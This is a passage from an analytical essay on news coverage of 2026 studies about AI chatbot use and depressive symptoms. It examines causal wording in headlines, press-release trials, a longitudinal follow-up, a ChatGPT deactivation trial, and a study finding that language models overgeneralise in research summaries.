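Publicity may have made university press releases more accurate. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (2020) reports that causal overstatement in press releases based on correlational data fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the first Sumner study attracted wide attention. The confidence intervals (16% to 45% and 6% to 25%) overlap a good deal, and the fall in overstatement in news stories was not significant. The paper acknowledges that a before-and-after comparison is also correlational, so something else could have caused the fall.

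Newspapers seem to pick up numbers from press releases, just as they pick up exaggerations. The German analysis cites earlier research in which newspapers mentioned absolute numbers and study limitations more often when the press release had done so. JAMA's notice raised the question of cause but contained no numbers. In the table, nine reports include the caveat and one gives the plain percentages, which is consistent with that research. Adding a third sentence to the notice with the figures 32% and 26% might have helped more than taking any further care over the word "associated".

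### Is "linked to" a safe wording?

Editors who require "linked to" or "associated with" assume that readers will understand these words as weaker than "causes". The opposing view is that many readers still infer that one thing causes the other, so the careful wording protects the publisher more than the reader.

*How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines* (Adams, Sumner and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments in which participants rated or ranked headlines by how strongly each one implied that one thing caused another. Their answers fell into three groups. They judged direct statements, such as "makes" and "increases", to be the most causal, followed by statements with "can", such as "can increase". They did not consistently distinguish between the expressions in the third group, which were "might cause", "linked to" and "associated with".

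Readers place "linked to" well below "causes", so the difference between the Geo.tv and Daily Times headlines mattered. Daily Times lost part of the benefit of its weaker headline by writing "can increase the likelihood" in its second sentence, a phrase that belongs to the middle group. But readers treat "linked to" much like "might cause", as a tentative claim about cause rather than a statement that two things occur together.

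The harm in writing "might cause" depends on the study. Here, "AI use might cause depression" is not false, since Perlis and colleagues said their results were consistent with it. But it omits the possibility that unhappy people turn to AI, so readers are left wondering only whether AI is bad for people.

Word order probably adds to this. Every headline in the table that mentions both AI and depression puts AI first, but the paper's figures support the reverse order equally well. Of the 5,485 people who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, 688 (about one in eight) used AI daily, compared with slightly under one in ten of everyone else. The headline "People with depressive symptoms are somewhat more likely to use AI every day" would have left quite a different impression, but none of the fourteen outlets used anything like it.

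The difference between "causes" and "linked to" may matter less in ordinary reading than in the experiments, because people who rank headlines side by side notice contrasts they would miss when scrolling past a single one. Ratings of how causal a headline sounds also don't show whether anyone would use AI less after reading it.

Geo.tv's article is a small piece of evidence from outside the laboratory about how readers understand phrases like "linked to". If its writer worked from NBC's report, as the shared wording suggests, a professional read NBC's "linked to" and wrote "causes".

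The most defensible position is that "linked to" is better than "causes" but not enough by itself. A verb cannot spell out the alternative explanations, so that takes a separate sentence, and Anadolu included one in a dispatch of about 130 words. Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of such additions, and their paper's title gives the result: *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*.

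### A trial of better press releases

The studies of exaggeration were observational, so they leave open whether press releases shape the news. Press officers and reporters may independently exaggerate some of the same research. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) addressed this in *Claims of causality in health news*, a trial that randomised press releases.

Nine press offices at journals, universities and funders supplied 312 health press releases, and the researchers randomly assigned each to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested matching the headline and main claims to the strength of the evidence, which meant cautious wording for correlational studies. For the second, they suggested stating explicitly whether the study could show cause and effect. They suggested both changes for the third group and neither for the fourth. They then coded 2,257 news items.

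The suggested changes made little difference when press releases were compared by assigned group. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases in the group assigned aligned wording and 52% in the others. However, press offices did not always accept the suggestions, and some press releases in the comparison groups were already cautious. The gap was much wider, at 60% against 32%, when press releases were compared by their actual wording. This second comparison addresses more directly whether wording matters, but it is not randomised, and the offices that accepted cautious wording may have differed from those that did not. The true effect probably lies between the two estimates.

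News reports repeated explicit caveats less often than cautious headlines. About 20% of news items included a caveat about causality when the press release had one, and almost none did when it lacked one. Nine of the fourteen reports on the AI survey included a caveat, which is a high share by comparison. However, the fourteen are not a random sample, and some of the caveats came from interviews or the paper rather than JAMA's notice.

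The trial also found no sign that cautious press releases attracted less coverage, which weakens the usual excuse for exaggeration, at least for press offices. But it measured whether stories appeared, not how many people clicked on them, so a website might still lose clicks by choosing "linked to" over "causes".

### Machine-written summaries

Some news sites now use language models to draft or rewrite articles, and these models also tend to overstate research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, looking for conclusions broader than the originals supported. One sign was a shift from the past tense, which describes what happened in a sample, to the present tense, which implies a general truth. Another was a finding rewritten as a recommendation.

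Most of the models overgeneralised even when instructed to be accurate. For DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, the rate ranged from 26% to 73%. Peters and Chin-Yee also reported that machine summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than human-written ones to contain broad generalisations. That claim is based on an odds ratio of 4.85. Because such generalisations were so common, the ratio of the two shares would be a good deal lower. The paper therefore made the same mistake as HealthDay and South First by presenting an odds ratio as if it were a ratio of shares.

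These results are hard to apply to the coverage of the AI survey. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones had replaced them by January 2026. Overgeneralising is also a different error from presenting an association as a cause.

Only two of the fourteen reports show signs of automated writing, and the signs are weak in both. One is 961 Today's February report, which contains a stray "Suggested title:". If a program did write that report, it kept the caveat about causation, and translation could just as easily explain why some of the wording became stronger.

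The other is the HealthDay text on WINK News, which is probably a machine translation. A study of summaries has little bearing on it, because a translation is supposed to keep everything in the original. Geo.tv's page, which has the only headline in the table with the word "causes", shows no sign of automated writing.

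## The follow-up that found no effect, and who reported it

On 13 May 2026, BMJ Mental Health published a second paper by the eight researchers behind the January survey. Perlis and colleagues examined whether frequent AI users later reported more depressive symptoms than everyone else, and found no significant difference.

The May paper was published after the January paper, but its data are older. They come from three survey waves between 18 June 2024 and 8 January 2025, whereas the January paper used answers from April and May 2025. For the May paper, the researchers used answers from people who had taken the survey more than once. They did not go back to the 20,847 people in the January paper to see how their mood had changed.

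### How to imitate a trial with survey data

The most reliable way to test whether AI use causes depressive symptoms would be to tell randomly chosen people to use it, tell others not to, and compare their moods later. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in traits nobody measured. In a target trial emulation, researchers write a plan for such an experiment, the "target trial", and then follow it as closely as existing data allow.

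*How work hours affect well-being*, which applied the method to a survey of 24,579 adults, lists the parts of the plan in order: who is eligible, when follow-up starts, what each group does, how people enter the groups, how long follow-up lasts, what the study measures, and which comparison it makes. The plan for AI and depression looks like this.

| Step | A randomised trial | The May paper |
|---|---|---|
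| Eligibility | Recruit adults | 19,099 survey participants aged 18 and over |
| Start of the clock ("time zero") | The day of assignment | The baseline survey |
| What the groups do | One uses AI several times a week or more, the other uses it less or not at all | The same, going by people's own reports |
| Assignment | A lottery | People had chosen for themselves |
| Follow-up | Question everyone again | 3,109 people answered again |
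| Outcome | PHQ-9 score | PHQ-9 score |
| Comparison | Average change in each group | Average change in each group, after weighting |

The choice of when to start follow-up can bias a study's results. Suppose researchers counted people as frequent users only if they had kept up the habit for six months, and included those six months in the follow-up. Anyone who felt worse and gave up AI after a month would be left out of the group, and AI would look safer than it is. *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure* explains that starting follow-up when people qualify and enter a group guards against this kind of error.

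Fixing the order of events also helps with reverse causation, the main problem with the January survey. In the May paper, people reported their AI use first and their mood later, and the researchers compared changes in mood. Someone who was depressed at the start would therefore count as evidence against AI only if they got worse. Some emulations take a further precaution. *Diet quality and depressive symptoms in older adults* repeated its analysis without people who had clinically relevant symptoms or took antidepressants at the start.

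Assignment is the hardest step of a trial to imitate with survey data, because researchers can adjust only for traits the survey recorded. According to the heart failure paper, it is "disputable" whether the method can reproduce the results of real trials.

The May paper has another weakness that a real trial could avoid. Its frequent users were already using AI several times a week at the baseline survey. If AI lowers people's mood in the first few weeks and their mood then stays low, most of the drop would have happened before that survey, and the later change would be close to zero. The paper is therefore a better test of whether people keep getting worse with continued use than of whether starting to use AI does harm.

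### How much harm the result rules out

At follow-up, the PHQ-9 scores of frequent users had changed by 0.18 points less than those of the comparison group (difference −0.18, 95% confidence interval −0.94 to 0.59). The negative difference very slightly favours frequent users, but the interval includes zero. Other definitions of the outcome did not produce a significant effect either.

The upper end of the interval, 0.59 points, is the largest average harm reasonably compatible with the data. It is smaller than both of the January study's main estimates, 1.08 and 0.86 points, and less than a third of the two-point change that patients in the UK study tended to notice.

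The January paper's intervals reach down to 0.55 and 0.35, so they overlap with those in the May paper, but overlapping intervals do not mean that two results agree. If both papers had measured the same thing in separate samples, a rough calculation suggests that chance would produce a gap as wide as the one between 1.08 and −0.18 less than 1% of the time. Something other than chance probably explains most of the gap.

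Perlis and colleagues favour the explanation that a confounder produced the earlier association. Reverse causation would also explain the results, since people whose low mood led them to AI would have high depression scores at baseline and no particular reason to get worse afterwards. But the results could also differ because of how the May study defined and followed its users, in which case AI might still do some harm.

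The May paper counted people as frequent users if they used AI several times a week, whereas the January paper's estimates were for daily use or more. If daily use raised scores by 1.08 points, less frequent use had no effect, and half of the May paper's frequent users used AI daily, the group's average would rise by only 0.54 points, which is inside the interval. The January paper's estimate for personal use, 0.31 points, is also inside it, although that estimate came from comparing purposes of use rather than frequencies.

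The loss of participants is more worrying. About 84% of the 19,099 people in the baseline survey did not return. The baseline survey included 2,862 frequent AI users, and if they returned at the same rate as everyone else, only about 470 of them had a second PHQ-9 score. Most reasons for leaving an online panel would not affect the result, but if frequent users who became depressed were especially likely to stop answering surveys, the follow-up would have missed the cases it was meant to detect. Dropout could also have biased the result in the other direction. Weighting can correct for differences that the researchers recorded at baseline, but not for what happened to people afterwards.

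The three waves also span less than seven months, so the paper cannot show what several years of use might do. The last answers date from January 2025, and people have since started using AI more often and using newer products.

### "Most adults" and the people an average can hide

Perlis and colleagues wrote that their result "does not support the premise" that AI use causes greater depressive symptoms. For clinicians, they wrote that AI use is "unlikely to cause" such symptoms in most US adults. The second claim is stronger, because a study can fail to find an effect that exists. The narrow interval gives that claim some support, but only if the 16% who returned resemble the rest and the researchers adjusted for the confounders that matter.

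An average alone also cannot support the word "most". If 5% of frequent users became worse by five points each and nobody else changed, the average would rise by a quarter of a point, well within the interval. The researchers looked for such people with causal forests, a machine-learning method that splits participants by their traits and checks whether the estimated effect differs between the groups. They found no significant differences (p = 0.81). But 5% of about 470 frequent users is roughly 23 people, and the method could easily miss them, particularly if they shared a trait that the survey did not ask about. The researchers acknowledged that they could not rule out harm to vulnerable people.

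The May paper further weakens Geo.tv's headline, which said that AI "causes" depression. The January survey gave no grounds for a causal claim, and the May paper provides some evidence against a general one. However, the headline was about emotional advice, which the May paper did not isolate either. Confiding in a chatbot may still harm some people, help others, or do both. Headlines that say "linked to" are still accurate, because the association in the January data remains.

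### One news report

English-language searches found only one news report on the May paper, *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*, from the trade publisher HMP Global Learning Network. In its headline on the January paper, HMP had described frequent AI use as "linked to increased depressive symptoms".

Both findings can be true, although a clinician who saw both headlines would think that one study had overturned the other. In the January paper, frequent users had more symptoms when surveyed. In the May paper, frequent users' symptoms did not rise more than other people's. "Finds No Effect on Later Depression" would have been a more accurate headline for the May paper, though it would still present a non-significant result as proof that there is no effect. The second article does not mention the January paper by name.

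HMP's summary also describes a study "involving 19,099 US adults", although only 3,109 of them provided outcome data. The article gives the smaller number further down, as the people for whom follow-up data "were available", but doesn't mention that these data were missing for five in six participants.

It does include the most useful sentence in the coverage, which quotes the researchers' discussion as saying that "prior cross-sectional findings may have arisen from confounding" and that effects across the population were probably modest on average. Their own January paper reported one of those cross-sectional findings. The quotation came too late for the January news reports, but any outlet could have added it in May.

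There is little sign that others did. A copy of South First's article saved in August still gives 14 February as the date of its last update. Daily Times had not corrected its report by 5 June, more than three weeks after the May paper came out, and Geo.tv's article has no correction note. These outlets may have covered the May paper in separate articles. The searches were only in English and did not check Geo.tv, Anadolu, Malay Mail, 961 Today or any Russian outlet by name, so they could easily have missed a report in Urdu, Turkish, Arabic or Russian.

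The researchers' own institutions were also slow to connect the two papers. Harvard Kennedy School, where one of the eight works, posted the May abstract on its website, but its summary of the January paper, in a copy saved after 13 May, does not mention the newer result. The summary also gives 25 to 44 as the age group with the most symptoms, although the highest estimate was for people aged 45 to 64. On 10 June, Lee published a commentary on the January paper. He called for longitudinal studies, which question the same people repeatedly, but did not cite the one that the same team had published in May. The omission is partly excusable because the journal accepted his text only nine days after the May paper appeared.

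Outlets that reported an association in January and explained that its cause was unknown had nothing to correct in May, though a line about the new paper would have made their articles more useful.

### A trial that took AI away

In November 2026 a Stanford-led team reported a randomised trial in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The team recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 assistants and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from any device.

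Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03), a small effect. Two weeks after the break ended, the gap was 0.16. The two-week group also reported more in-person contact with others. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot.

The trial did not include a depression questionnaire among its listed outcomes, and loneliness is not the same as depression. It measured participants' emotional state and wider psychological well-being and found no significant effect on either. This result fits the May paper better than it fits Geo.tv's headline, although two weeks may be too short for a change in social life to affect mood.

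The result gives some support to the idea that AI displaces human company. This was unexpected because 84.4% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, while several January reports had attributed the danger to using AI for emotional support and implied that using it at work was harmless. If Zhao and colleagues are right, asking a chatbot for a recipe or for help with a slide might also leave people with less company.

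Some doubts about the trial remain despite randomisation. Participants knew what they had given up and reported their own loneliness. All of them had been willing to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to AI. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group did not finish, perhaps because the first group stood to earn an $80 bonus and the second less than $6. The researchers also changed their main statistical model after registering their plan, though they report similar estimates from a model closer to the original. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, helped pay the participants but had no role in the design or analysis.

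Dolan's (2026) headline, *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, contains two causal verbs. This time the study's design justifies them, because the researchers randomly chose who gave up AI for two weeks. The headline also names the outcome the researchers measured instead of calling it depression.

### Two more surveys of young adults

Two further surveys reported in the autumn again found associations. The first covered nearly 100,000 young adults. Those who asked AI about their health had 46% greater odds of screening positive for depression, according to the University of Florida's press release of 25 September, *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression*. The data date from 2023 and 2024, so most or all of them are older than the data in the May paper.

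Unlike JAMA's January notice, the release gave the plain percentages. About 47% of people who asked AI about their health screened positive for depression, compared with 38% of those who did not. Reporters could see from these figures that the first group was about 24% more likely to screen positive, not 46%.

The release was nearly as good on cause. The words "may signal" in its headline present AI use as a possible sign of distress, not its source. The text explains that the findings do not establish that AI causes anxiety or depression. It also says they do not establish that people with these conditions are "necessarily more likely" to ask AI about their health, which is a slip. People with these conditions were more likely to do so in the sample, because an association works in both directions, but the survey could not show that their condition was the reason. Several paragraphs then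 describe how repeated questions to a chatbot might worsen a person's worries, so a reader could still come away thinking mainly about harm.

The second survey, by researchers at Rutgers and Harvard, appeared in JAMA Network Open in November. It asked 1,500 people aged 18 to 24 whether they had used a chatbot for mental health support, the activity in Geo.tv's headline. About 34% had done so at some point, and 27% had in the past month. Those recent users more often had marked symptoms of depression and anxiety. The January paper had found no significant association in this age group, but it had asked how often people used AI for any purpose.

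Neuroscience News' *One in Three Young Adults Turn to AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2026) described chatbot use as "linked to" higher symptoms. The Ukrainian report, 24 Канал's *Молодь дедалі частіше звертається до ШІ замість психологів*, also described a link, but its headline, which means "Young people increasingly turn to AI instead of psychologists", describes an increase that a single survey cannot show.

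In Spain, the January pattern repeated almost exactly. The headline of Libertad Digital's *El peligro de usar ChatGPT como psicólogo* (2026) continues "agrava la depresión en los jóvenes" ("worsens depression in young people"), while the line directly below it uses "asocia" ("associates"). The article also reports the symptoms among those who used chatbots most regularly, which suggests that more use went with more distress, but the comparison seems to have been between people who had used them in the past month and people who had not.

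A Russian doctor, Хусаинов (Khusainov), made the opposite inference in *Треть молодых людей обращались к чат-ботам за психологической поддержкой*, published on the site Medical Insider on 1 December. He told readers that the survey showed a link and not a cause, then wrote that, most likely, people who already feel bad turn to chatbots more often, and not the other way round. The survey could not establish that direction either. His guess is reasonable, because people seldom look for mental health support unless something is already troubling them. He did not mention the May paper, which he could have cited in support.
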